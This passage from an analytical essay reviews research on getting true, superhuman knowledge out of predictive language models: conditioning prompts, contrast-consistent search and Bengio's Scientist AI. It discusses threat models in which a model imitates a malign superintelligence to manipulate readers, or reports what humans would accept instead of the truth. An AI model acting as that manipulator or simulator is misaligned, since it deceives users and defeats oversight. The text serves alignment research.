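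The list of correct answers changes how much weight the model gives each source. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and human writers can only guess, so they are right half the time. The model also gives odds of one to a million to a source that is right 99% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. After 20 correct answers the two kinds of source are about equally likely, and after 30 the odds favor the more accurate one by about 800 to 1. The prediction is still a weighted average over sources, but almost all of the weight is now on a source that doesn't exist. This requires the model to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the argument usually comes with a second one about whether models represent truth internally.

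The reasoning seems sound for a near-perfect predictor, but no human could write the list if nobody knows the answers.

The list could use questions that people have settled since the training text ended, such as the results of recent trials, so that nobody could have given the answers when that text was written. But the same list could come from an author who gives true answers or from one who gives the answers people will accept after investigating. These authors agree on every question that people can settle, so the model can't determine from the list, however long it is, which of them to imitate. They may disagree on questions that people can't check, and if the model imitates the second author there, it behaves as a human simulator.

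In some areas, a person can write a question by starting from the answer. For example, she can multiply two large primes she has chosen and ask for the factors. But few questions can be written this way, and it is unclear whether a model that has learned to predict correct factors has also learned to predict correct medical answers.

People could also write down their best guesses, but a few mistakes would make the source look unreliable. A source that is right 99% of the time is wrong 1% of the time, and a guesser is wrong 50% of the time, so each mistake divides the odds that the answers came from the reliable source rather than the guesser by 50. It takes nearly six correct answers to offset one mistake. If people are often wrong about the questions on the list, the model will infer an author who is often wrong, and its own answers will often be wrong too.

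### Authors who do not exist

The prompt can also describe a better-informed author. Something similar has worked in simpler settings. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, an earlier system trained on records of attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. When a user prompted it with a high score, it could perform better than the best attempt in its training data. The task supplied those scores, but a claim about the world can be labelled as true or false only if someone already knows which it is.

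Hubinger and colleagues tried a text example, prompting a version of GPT-3.5 to write about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that unfortunately there was no single solution, which is a good prediction of what an article with that title would say. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organization, the model wrote that the report would give a full solution. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model predicted a text that claims to solve the problem. It may not have been the model's best attempt at solving it.

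One could try to describe someone who knows more by using a date in the future. To predict what researchers will write in 2050, a model would have to predict what they will have discovered by then. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the models of the time instead wrote what a person today would write under a false date. One version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper extracts dated after 2022 to be fake, although it accepted the same extracts with earlier dates. This is weak evidence, because the model also accepted an article about snow in New York dated July.

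They suggest two changes to training. Developers could train a model on text in date order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. Or they could label every document with its true date and web address, so that a user can request an article from a given site in a given year. Without such a change, a model may treat a prompt as text that nobody in the present could have written, and continue it as fiction or parody.

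Forecasts pose a further difficulty because they can change what they predict. If a model forecasts that a share price will fall and its users sell in response, the price falls. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might favour forecasts that come true because people read them. Such a forecast would be true, but the model's only grounds for it would be its own influence.

### Who else could have written it

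Hubinger and colleagues object to prompts of this kind mainly because of the author that the model infers. They compare a prompt for an exceptionally strong chess game played in 1990 with the same prompt for 2022. The most likely players in 1990 were human champions, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, the better the text that a prompt describes, the more likely it is that an AI system wrote it. They fear that this system might be malign, in which case its text would be an attempt to manipulate the reader.

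The predictor would not have to be malign itself, or even very capable. They compare it to a person who does his best to say whatever a hostile superintelligence would say, and who would be a bad adviser even with ordinary human abilities. The training text need not contain examples of hostile superintelligences either, as long as the model gives some probability to their existence.

Some numbers illustrate their argument. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing, and q the probability that the prompt's text would appear without one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a system could make almost any text appear, including the prompt. If it would certainly produce this exact text, the odds of a malign author to an ordinary one are about p to q. Suppose p is one in a million. If q is one in ten thousand, an ordinary author is 100 times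 as likely as a malign one. If q is one in a billion, a malign author is 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary one. It is a strong assumption that the system would produce exactly this text, since it might do something else. Hubinger and colleagues note that if the chance is smaller, a prompt can be correspondingly more improbable before the danger begins.

Thirty correct answers that no human could give make a non-human author more likely, but they do not show that the author is honest. A malign author that wanted the reader's trust would be just as likely as an honest one to give each correct answer, so no number of them can distinguish the two.

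As evidence that models draw such inferences, Hubinger and colleagues cite a GPT-3.5 article about the future of AI that ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. But they note that the model's further training may have taught it to describe itself this way. The objection therefore rests mostly on how an ideal predictor ought to reason, and applies to real models only to the extent that they reason like one.

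### Ways to keep the author human

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests several ways to make the model less likely to predict what an AI would write. Developers could ask only about the next few months, or describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or even a nuclear war after which a few surviving researchers carry on their work for decades. None of this helps if the model predicts that a malign system already exists, because such a system could have faked the evidence of the disaster. Developers could avoid that by training only on text from before powerful AI, but they would lose a lot of useful data. They could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns not to predict any. But some would probably slip through, and a malign system could persuade humans to write text on its behalf.

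Other remedies allow an AI author but aim to make it safe. A prompt could describe a world in which developers had built AI by some reliable method, though the prompt's writer would need a good idea of what that method was. Or users could accept only proofs that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would get far, since people know how to use such proofs for hardly any of the things they would want from a powerful system.

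Users could also make the request itself less improbable by splitting it into many separate prompts, each asking for a small piece of research that humans might plausibly do in a short time. They could not feed the results of one prompt into the next, since a year's research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. If each prompt independently has a probability p of producing a malign author, they should also expect to meet one after about 1/p prompts. Users could instead ask the model how best to prompt it, since working that out is a smaller achievement for a human than solving the whole problem.

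The last remedy is to ask the model only for what humans could write. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompts can extend the safe range from what an average person could write to what any conceivable human, or group of humans, could write. Beyond that, they expect the model to infer that the author is an AI, almost regardless of the prompt.

That limit still leaves room for some superhuman knowledge, which is defined here as claims that no existing source would make, because a conceivable human might make some of them. Someone who had read the specialists' three papers would assert X, and review articles covering three neighbouring fields are common. A prompt for such an article therefore gives little evidence that its author is a machine. Whether the predictor would then assert X depends on whether it can combine the findings. The network in the two-fact experiment combined facts correctly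 on only about a third of the questions until it learned to write out the intermediate step.

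## The view that truth is represented inside even when it is never stated

A predictor may compute that X is true without ever writing X. Collin Burns (2022) argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that a capable enough language model will compute whether a sentence is true even when no human knows. If so, researchers might be able to read the result from the model's activations, and it would matter much less that the model hedges when it continues a specialist's paper.

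Burns imagined a future model, GPT-n, that could predict news articles from their dates so well that it must represent the world very accurately. Human raters could not simply train such a model to give the answers it represents as true, because on the hardest questions they could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. He assumed the model would not try to hide its representations.

### Why prediction might require truth

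Neural networks learn features that help with their task. Image networks learn to detect edges, and language models learn to track the tone of a passage, since a gloomy review usually stays gloomy. Burns expects truth to be useful in the same way. A text that has been true so far will probably stay true, so a model can predict later sentences better if it represents whether the earlier ones were true.

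Burns uses the hypothetical list of very hard questions with correct answers to extend the argument from statements people can judge to statements only the model can evaluate. If the model continues the list correctly, it must have detected that the earlier answers were correct, because their correctness is its evidence about the author. It has then computed the truth of answers that no human could assess.

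The inference seems right for any model that continues the list correctly. It is less clear why training would produce such a model, because ordinary text contains almost no lists of this kind. Suppose a text answers yes-or-no questions beyond human knowledge, and the model assigns probability w to its author being right 99% of the time and the remaining probability to its author guessing. By working out the right answer, the model can raise its probability for that answer from 50% to 50% + 49% × w, which lowers its average loss by about 0.48w². If w is one in ten, the reduction is about 0.005 per answer. If w is one in a million, it is about half a trillionth, far too small to affect training.

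Training can also reward the same knowledge in another way, because a model that combines the specialists' three findings is better at predicting the report of a later trial. This is a reason for the model to work out whether X is true, but not to use the result whenever the sentence "X is true" appears in a prompt.

Burns hypothesizes that GPT-n will represent the truth of superhuman statements by default, or will do so after a modest change. That change could be to its training, or it could be a prompt suggesting that a truthful superhuman author could have written the text. He thinks getting a model to represent whether a statement is true is much easier than getting it to output the answer. Such a prompt would raise w, but it can only draw on abilities the network already has, so changing the training looks more dependable.

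He also guessed that the models of 2022 had features corresponding very roughly to what a human would say is true, but no separate feature for what the model itself takes to be true. He expected that feature to appear only in future superhuman models. If he was right, no experiment on the models of the time could have found what he was looking for.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns thought a feature for truth could be found without labeling any statements as true or false, for two reasons. First, a network's activations at a given point are a long list of numbers, and many features correspond to a direction, meaning that a fixed weighted sum of those numbers gives the feature's value. Second, if a statement is true, its negation is false, and few other features of a sentence behave like that.

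Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method called contrast-consistent search on these two ideas. They take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). They run both versions through the model and record its activations. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which word came last. A linear probe turns the resulting activations for each version into a number p between 0 and 1, which they hope is the probability that this version is true.

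The probe has no answer key. Its training minimizes the following loss over n questions:

L = (1/n) Σ { [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]² }

The first squared term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this, because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is near 0. Some possible outputs for the question about cats show how the terms work together.

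| p(x⁺), "Yes" | p(x⁻), "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 for the outputs in the top row. The last two rows have the same loss, although one of them denies that cats are mammals. A probe that is wrong about everything therefore gets the same loss as one that is right about everything, and someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test questions and kept the better one. This guarantees a score of at least 50%, but it also means the test used some labels.

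"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search on six language models and ten sets of questions, with tasks such as identifying the tone of a film review, the topic of a news article or the more sensible ending to a story. The averages leave out one model that had already been trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them answer "yes" and "no" equally often. A probe trained on the models' activations with the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the method's improvement over asking directly was about a quarter of the probe's.

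Burns and colleagues also tried to separate what a model represents from what it outputs by putting a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote in the paper weakens the evidence that the model represented correct answers it did not output. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had much the same effect, so an unusual prompt may have been enough to make its answers less accurate. The result also held only for activations in the part of the network that processes the question. In the part that generates the answer, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

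People had supplied the correct answers for all ten sets, so a probe that had found "what a human would say" would have scored just as well as one that had found the truth. Burns acknowledged that the results did not show that future models would represent truth in a simple way where humans don't know the answer, that existing models had beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone could tell a model's beliefs apart from what a human would say. Nor did they show that the method could recover superhuman knowledge or catch a model that was actively deceiving its users. He took them to show that a probe can classify answers as true or false with surprising accuracy from unlabelled activations. A commenter on the post found even this less surprising than he did, because they expected a model about to give an answer to have a clean internal feature close to that answer. Later tests found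 that the method often picks out a prominent feature of the text other than truth.

### Knowledge that never reaches the sentence

Burns listed three worries about applying the method to GPT-n. He thought more work could fix the method's unreliability, and he took the other two worries more seriously.

One is that a model might have superhuman knowledge and never connect it to language. He compares this to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games better than any person. It must have some superhuman concepts of what makes a position good, but nothing links them to words. GPT-n does process text, but it could still fail to check the sentences it reads against what it knows. Burns and colleagues write in their paper that the model must be capable of judging whether the input is true and must also be actively doing so. They say it is unclear when both conditions hold.

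In the specialists' case, the network might combine the three findings only when it predicts a trial result. When it processes "X is true" in a specialist's paper, it may compute only whether such a specialist would write that. A probe applied to this sentence would then detect the specialist's caution. To avoid this, researchers could put X where its truth affects the next words, such as just before the result in a trial report. But the activations there may contain only a prediction of the report's text, and no such report exists for uncheckable claims.

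The commenter found this the more troubling of the two worries, especially for future models trained less on human text, because their training would do less to keep their knowledge in a form close to human sentences. He asked whether methods like this one work on networks that play Go, which are not trained on sentences. Burns replied that he was already working on that sort of question.

### A feature for what humans would say

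The other serious worry is that the probe finds the wrong feature. A model trained on human text is likely to represent what a human would say, and this feature also flips when a statement is negated. On questions that people can answer, a probe reading this feature would give probabilities near 1 and 0, so its loss would also be near zero.

Burns hoped to solve this by elimination. He expected GPT-n to represent only a few "truth-like" features consistently, because it would often be useful to work out whether a statement is true, or whether a human would think so, but seldom whether Bill Gates in particular would. Researchers could find one such feature, then search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had found them all. If truth was among these candidates, they would then only have to identify which one it was. He imagined between two and eight candidates,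 and thought that even 1,024 would be manageable, since picking one out of 1,024 takes only ten yes-or-no answers.

There may be far more such directions. Another commenter described a network that stores each fact along its own axis, with the fact and its negation at opposite points. The correct direction combines all the axes with the right signs, but any other choice of signs is equally consistent under negation. Twenty facts stored this way give 2²⁰, or about a million, directions with a low loss. The commenter thought it unlikely that real networks store single facts like this, but they might store groups of claims, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects, and combine the groups to work out the truth when required. Somebody replied, correctly, that a network of limited size cannot compute exponentially many different things, but the search can return any direction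 with a low loss, whether or not the network uses it.

*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* raised a similar doubt, and its author emailed Burns about it. Burns answered that it "empirically just seems like the method works rather than finding some weirder features". This satisfied the author. The method's success is evidence against the strangest directions, since most of them would get half of the test questions wrong, but it isn't evidence against a feature for what humans would say, since that feature would also get the test questions right.

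### The 50/50 test

Burns proposed a test, which he credits to Beth Barnes, to distinguish the human feature from the model's own. GPT-n has more knowledge than humans, so it should be able to answer some questions that they can't. On these questions, the human feature should give a probability close to 50/50, meaning "I don't know", while the feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0 or 1. Researchers could run the test without knowing any of the answers, as long as they knew which questions people have no opinion on.

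The contrast may be weaker in practice. If the human feature represents experts rather than the public, it won't be at 50% in the specialists' case, and the test will have to distinguish a specialist's 80% from the model's 98.5%.

A third commenter objected that humans are often confident and wrong, particularly when they believe they have all the relevant information, and that the human feature would then be confident too. Burns replied that researchers can choose the questions and leave out any on which people have firm opinions. The commenter accepted that this might work. The test is meant to identify the right feature, which researchers could then apply to the questions people get wrong.

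But the reply works only if a feature that passes on open questions also tracks the truth elsewhere. A feature could match the human view wherever people have settled on one and the model's own answer where they have not. It would pass because it would be confident on every open question the model can answer, yet it would still repeat each misconception about knuckles and mirrors. A model might well have a use for such a feature, since it describes what an author would write if he knew much more than anyone alive but didn't want to contradict his readers.

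The test also doesn't help when the model is unsure. Suppose, as before, that it can settle 50 questions out of 1,000 and has no idea about the rest. Its own feature is then near 50/50 on 950 of them, just as the human feature is, and researchers can't tell in advance which 50 to look at. They could search for a feature that is mostly undecided but occasionally very confident, but a probe with some random error would look much the same. Contrast-consistent search makes the problem worse because its loss penalizes doubt. A probability of 70% adds 0.09 to the loss and 50% adds 0.25, even when the model really is that unsure, whereas false certainty adds nothing.

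A human feature could even look confident without containing any extra knowledge. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals for getting models to report their latent knowledge, gives this possibility as a counterexample to rewarding answers that vary more. A system that simulates a human can use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what the human has seen, then answer as if that world were real. Its answers are then definite. They should also agree with one another, because they all describe the same world, so a search for contradictions would not expose them. A linear direction in the activations is unlikely to do this, but the risk is greater for larger probes trained on open questions with a loss that rewards confidence.

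A rival feature that is informed as well as confident is harder to rule out. A model that predicts articles by date might represent what experts will say in 2050, once they have investigated the questions that are open today. The feature for the future expert would be confident on those questions, while present humans are not, so it would pass. Researchers could try to detect it with questions that no one will ever be able to settle, such as whether the sun was shining over a weather station that didn't record it. The future expert should be undecided on these if she has no more evidence than we do, while a model that had inferred the answer would be confident. This would extend the 50/50 test to uncheckable knowledge, but someone would still have to guess correctly which questions the model can answer and the experts of 2050 can't.

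Burns considered a different informed rival, a feature for what a misaligned AI system would say. He suggested a way to tell it apart from the feature for the honest view when researchers have both but don't know which is which. The misaligned system lies on the questions where the two features disagree. To lie deliberately, it has to keep track of when it is lying, so its simulation should contain more information that predicts the disagreements than the simulation of the honest view does. Researchers could identify the misaligned feature by measuring which simulation predicts the disagreements better. He offered this only as a rough sketch, and it depends on the simulation of the honest view not containing information about the same topics for other reasons.

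Another suggestion in the comments was to test other logical rules besides negation. If a feature marks P as true, and marks "P implies Q" as true, it should also mark Q as true. A superhuman model's own beliefs would probably pass such tests more often than its representation of human beliefs, since people contradict themselves. The tests would be much less useful for telling the model's beliefs apart from those of the future expert, who presumably contradicts herself less than we do.

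### Whether truth is simpler to decode

The first commenter thought that all this depended on how simple it is to decode the truth from GPT-n, assuming that GPT-n represents it in some form. A probe, like any trained system, tends to settle on the simplest rule that gives a low loss. One such rule is to report the truth. Another is to use everything the model knows to produce whatever answer minimizes the loss, which on human-labelled questions means the answer a human would give. The commenter considered the key hypothesis to be that reporting the truth is the simpler rule. If it is, ordinary training with labels should also work, provided that it favours simple rules, and methods without labels have less of a special advantage than Burns had claimed.

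*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the same competition. There may be a simple way to translate an AI system's picture of the world into honest answers, and training may find it. But predicting how a human would answer is also natural to learn, especially for a system whose task already requires it to predict humans.

To simulate a human's answers, a Go program would have to build a model of human opinion from nothing, so an honest readout might well be simpler. A language model already has a model of human opinion. In his reply to the commenter, Burns suspected that current models represent, more or less linearly, whether a human would say a statement is true. A linear probe that reads this feature has as many adjustable numbers as one that reads the truth. If both features exist as directions, simplicity can't distinguish them, so something like the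 50/50 test is needed to tell which one a probe has found.

The two disagreed less than their arguments suggest. The commenter did not find Burns's case for the hypothesis very convincing where a model understands things that humans don't. But he gave the hypothesis better than even odds, at least for some time past human level, and said it would take something "kind of crazy" for all of the approaches to fail. Burns put the hypothesis at about 75 to 80%, and wondered whether the commenter was at about 60%. Most of Burns's estimate came from the second half of the hypothesis, that a suitable prompt or some adjustment to the training would make the model represent truth if it did not already. These are guesses about models that did not yet exist, and are mainly useful for showing that even the advocate of this view did not expect ordinary prediction to be enough by itself.

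Burns asked what would make truth harder to represent than sentiment, which language models already capture well. One difference is that sentiment affects an author's choice of words, so nearly every review in the training data gives the model practice at telling gloomy text from cheerful text. But a sentence stating a claim that nobody has evaluated reads the same whether the claim is true or false, and the evidence is in other documents.

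### Whether a true state is a belief

Burns writes of what GPT-n "actually believes". He suspected that future models would have beliefs in a more meaningful sense than the models of 2022, though he did not know exactly what sense. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. They reason that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who is not the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine that he is without making a mistake, but he would be mistaken to believe it. A predictor's internal states exist to help it match its training data, so a false state that does this well is not defective. Hofweber and colleagues add that further training which rewards truthful answers could make truth the standard for some of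 these states, and so turn them into beliefs.

Even someone who rejects this account of belief can learn something practical from it. Suppose every thermometer in a region has always read two degrees too high, and every text about the region reports those readings. A model could represent the true temperature and the error, or only the readings. Both would predict the texts equally well, but representing only the readings is simpler. Hofweber and colleagues allow for this kind of case, in which the best way to learn the data is through an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world. If the model learned that picture, a probe for truth would find the readings. No consistency test would reveal the mistake, because the readings are consistent with one another, and the model would report a temperature two degrees too high with full confidence.

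### The ideally informed source

One commenter doubted that a model would ever need to represent truth separately from the worldview of the best generally accurate authors. A feature for that worldview could extend to questions the authors had never considered and still miss errors they all share. Burns agreed that this was probably right by default in many settings. But he thought truth improves prediction in at least some settings, such as the list of correct superhuman answers, and suspected that this would be enough.

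The doubt grows if we imagine better and better informed authors, up to one who knows everything and answers every question honestly. She asserts X if and only if X is true, so the probability that she would assert X equals the probability of X. No experiment could then distinguish a feature for one from a feature for the other, and a feature for what this ideal author would say seems to be just a feature for truth. If so, a claim that no human would make can distinguish truth from what actual humans say, but not from what she would say.

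This objection is correct but harmless in practice. Anyone who could find out what an omniscient and honest author would say would have what Burns was looking for. Sources that fall slightly short of this ideal cause the difficulty. A reviewer who has read all three specialists' papers is better informed than anyone alive, but she knows nothing outside her field. The experts of 2050 will share some errors that nobody has discovered by then. The author who will not contradict his readers knows the truth about knuckles but does not state it. Each of these sources can be confident on questions where present humans have no opinion, so a feature that passes the 50/50 test might represent what any of them would say.

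## The view that training should treat facts as hidden causes of what people write

Features that represent what various people would say can help a network predict human text, so anyone searching the network for features that represent truth has to rule those out. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this search by changing the training task. Their model would estimate the probability that a claim is true, using what people have written as evidence.

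Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues call their design Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build an alternative to today's leading models. The researchers' 2025 plan combined a world model, which generates explanatory theories from observations, with an inference machine, which calculates probabilities from those theories. Their 2026 paper concentrates on the part that calculates the probabilities, which it calls the Predictor.

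### Turning text into records

The Predictor works only with statements, which are sentences that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" is not a statement, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. Before training begins, a program would convert all the source material into factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation gives a measured value, the output of a program, or a proven result. A communication act records who said what, where and when. Nearly all ordinary text would become communication acts, including what scientists write about their theories.

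For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The program would record that the website said this and treat the claim itself as a hypothesis. The Predictor should give that hypothesis almost no probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

Sentences without a source, which Bengio and colleagues call factual syntax, are therefore reserved for observations, computations, proofs and hypotheses. The right answer to a question in this form comes from Bayes' rule:

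Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is any context the user supplies, and Dₙ is the set of n training records. P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world that favours models with short descriptions. The training objective is zero only if the Predictor's answer equals Pₙ on every question in a large fixed family, so resembling a human answer does not in itself improve the objective.

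The paper sets requirements for the conversion program but gives no finished algorithm, and the results depend heavily on how the program sorts claims. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact but want the current scientific consensus left open to doubt, so someone has to decide which claims count as verified. If the program labels a false claim as a fact, the posterior gives it a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower that. A program written in 1970 might have made this mistake with the claim that stress causes stomach ulcers. The paper's remedy is to treat a claim as a communication act by default and to check the data for suspicious records.

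They argue that the conversion loses nothing. For any opening passage and any token, one can write a statement that is true if that token comes next. The probabilities of all such statements make up an ordinary next-token prediction. A user could therefore also use a Predictor close to its target to find out what a specialist would write. They have not tested this.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

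The Predictor is a neural network that can answer a question in one step. Bengio and colleagues compare this to intuition, which is fast but may be incoherent on unfamiliar questions. They add a second model, the Explainer, to produce slower answers. It proposes a few further statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor then estimates how probable those statements are, and how probable the answer is if they are true or false. The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, which is necessary because no computer could average over every statement that might matter.

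A sketch of a proof is one example of such a statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Predictor at first assigns a conjecture a probability of 40%. The Explainer then proposes a sketch, and the Predictor assigns a 90% probability to the sketch being sound. If the sketch is sound, the conjecture is true. If it isn't, the Predictor assigns the conjecture a probability of 30%. The conjecture's new probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 93%. The program can repeat this with other sketches, average the results, and show the sketches to the user.

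In the two-fact experiment by Abreu and colleagues, the network did far better when it wrote down the entity linking the two facts, which gives some reason to expect intermediate statements to help the Explainer. But the researchers had trained the network to write that entity, whereas the Explainer would have to learn on its own which statements help.

### Three authors and a well

This example, also with invented numbers, shows how the design distinguishes a claim's truth from its popularity. Let X be the claim that a village well contains arsenic, with a prior probability of 20%. A chemist, a reporter and a blogger who enjoys alarming his readers all assert X.

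| Author | Asserts X if it is true | Asserts X if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Reporter | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Blogger | 80% | 80% | 1 |

If the authors work independently, the odds on X go from 1:4 to (1 × 12 × 2 × 1):4, or 6:1, which is a probability of 85.7%.

Now suppose a cautious health officer is about to publish her report. She would assert X 30% of the time if it is true and 1% if it is false, so the probability that she will assert it is 0.857 × 0.30 + 0.143 × 0.01, or about 26%. The probability that a second blogger with the same habits as the first will assert X is 80%. A next-token predictor would give one of these two figures, depending on whose text it had to continue. The Predictor could give both, but if a user asks about the well, it should give 85.7%, the probability that X is true. If all three original authors had been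 such bloggers, the probability of X would have stayed at 20%, and the next blogger would still have asserted it 80% of the time.

If the reporter merely copied the chemist, however, her article adds no evidence, and the odds are 3:1, or 75%. To account for this, the Explainer has to propose copying as another possible cause of what she wrote. The Predictor must also learn from the records how reliable each author is, which is one reason the records include the source, venue and date.

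It may seem odd that training could teach the Predictor anything about X when no record states whether X is true. That is the purpose of Requirement 4.6. Whenever a question involves somebody's assertion of a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible hidden causes. The probability that the chemist asserts X then becomes

P(X) × 0.60 + P(not X) × 0.05.

If the Predictor gives X a probability of 20%, it gives the chemist's assertion 16%, and its loss when she makes it is 1.83 (the negative logarithm of the assertion's probability, as for a language model). If it had given X 50%, the loss would have been 1.12, so training on her assertion raises the probability of X. The blogger's assertion has no such effect, because it is equally probable whether X is true or false.

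### Whether "X is true" would mean that X is true

Requirement 4.6 gives the Predictor a variable with the right name, but Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions to guarantee that the variable also has the right meaning.

Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the causal models that best explain the records will usually give facts a central part. People's beliefs mostly come from how things are, so facts come before assertions in the chain of causes. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of people say about it in different places. Facts also constrain one another, whereas accurate records of what people say can include assertions that contradict each other.

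Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data justify it. If the meaning stays unclear, the Predictor's answer should be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues expect the meaning to become clear because the hypothesis uses the same words as people's assertions and also has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions. A variable with a different hidden meaning would fit these less well and take longer to describe.

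This argument depends heavily on measurements. Suppose that the records on some subject consist only of people affirming or denying claims. One causal model has these people right 80% of the time. Another has them wrong 80% of the time and gives every claim the opposite truth value. Both models fit the records equally well. Contrast-consistent search had the same ambiguity, because its results did not show which end of its scale meant "true". A sensible prior would favour the first model, and so would measurements on other subjects if they showed that the same people were right about those subjects.

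A harder rival is a variable for whether informed people accept X. It lies between the fact and the text, and often predicts the text better than the fact does. Assumption 4.10 also allows a causal model to include this variable. "X is true" could then come to mean that informed people accept X, since the two differ only where informed people are wrong or undecided. When they are wrong about something testable, a measurement can expose the difference. For uncheckable claims, the data may fit both readings, and a Predictor that satisfies Assumption 4.11 should then divide its probability between them. In the specialists' case, a Predictor might put 70% on the intended reading, which gives an answer of 98.5%, and 30% on the acceptance reading, which gives perhaps 2%. It would answer about 70%, which is well above what any reader of the specialists' conclusions would guess but far below what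 the findings support.

### A claim that nobody has asserted

The specialists' papers are a harder case for this design than the well, because none of them asserts X. Each paper reports a finding and says that X merits further study, so Requirement 4.6 makes the Explainer consider whether the finding is real and whether X does merit further study. Nothing requires it to consider whether X is true, because Bengio and colleagues do not require the Explainer to propose claims that nobody has made. They do not discuss a case like this, so this account of what their design would do is an inference from their definitions.

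Those definitions do give X a correct answer. The Predictor's target depends on the evidence for a statement, whether or not anybody has asserted it, so a Predictor that has reached the target should give 98.5% to a user who asks about X. The hedges do not lower this figure, because a specialist who knows only her own finding will hedge regardless of whether X is true. Once the Predictor has taken her finding into account, her hedge adds no evidence about X.

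The Predictor gets even the findings from what people have said. Suppose each finding has a probability of 80% if X is true and 20% if X is false, and each paper has a 5% chance of reporting the opposite of what its author found. The likelihood ratio for each paper then falls from 4 to about 3.3, and the probability of X falls from 98.5% to 97.4%.

The paper comes closest to such a case in a remark about statements like "the posterior probability of X is above 95%". Once the prior and the data are fixed, this is a mathematical claim with a definite answer, even if no human ever wrote it down, and even if X concerns something unobservable, such as a person's intentions. With enough computation, the Predictor should get such claims right. If users know that its answers are within 2 percentage points of the target, and it gives X a probability of 98%, they can conclude that the target is above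 95%.

The Explainer might not bring up X without being asked, even though X helps to explain the data. A model that treats the three findings as unrelated gives each a probability of 50%, and all three together 12.5%. A model in which X is their common cause gives all three together 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%, which favours the common cause by a factor of about 2.1. But a prior that favours short descriptions typically halves a model's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so the three findings offset only about one extra bit. Even ten such findings would give a factor of only 55, which offsets fewer than six.

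Adding X may require almost no extra description if X is a familiar kind of claim. For example, if X says that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, a general rule about drugs and blood pressure, learned from thousands of other cases, already connects X to the findings. But if X requires a new concept, its connection to the findings must be described separately, and three findings could not justify that extra description. The design therefore looks better suited to unstated claims of a familiar form than to new theories.

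A user can avoid the problem by asking about X directly. An astronomer who suspected an unseen planet could ask about each degree of its likely path across the sky in turn, but one who had never thought of an unseen planet would need the Explainer to suggest it. Even when a user asks about X, the Explainer has to bring the right evidence together. If it recalled only two of the specialists' three findings, its answer would be 94.1%.

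### Subjects with few measurements

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that the Predictor would rarely see factual syntax outside mathematics and formal science, since most other text consists of communication acts. It might then fail to learn to answer questions in that syntax on other subjects. They reply that Requirement 4.6 gives it practice on every subject, because people make claims about everything and the truth of each claim becomes part of the training. Medical studies, repeated experiments and checked proofs also provide direct practice. Bengio and colleagues expect the structure of language to let the Predictor apply this skill to statements it has not seen, but describe this as a premise to be tested.

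The reply is weakest for superhuman knowledge. Under Requirement 4.6, the Predictor gets no practice on claims that nobody asserts, so its answers about them depend entirely on what it has learned from other claims. A Predictor that had learned to track informed opinion instead of truth would still do well on most of those other claims, just as a model that imitates experts would do well on *TruthfulQA*.

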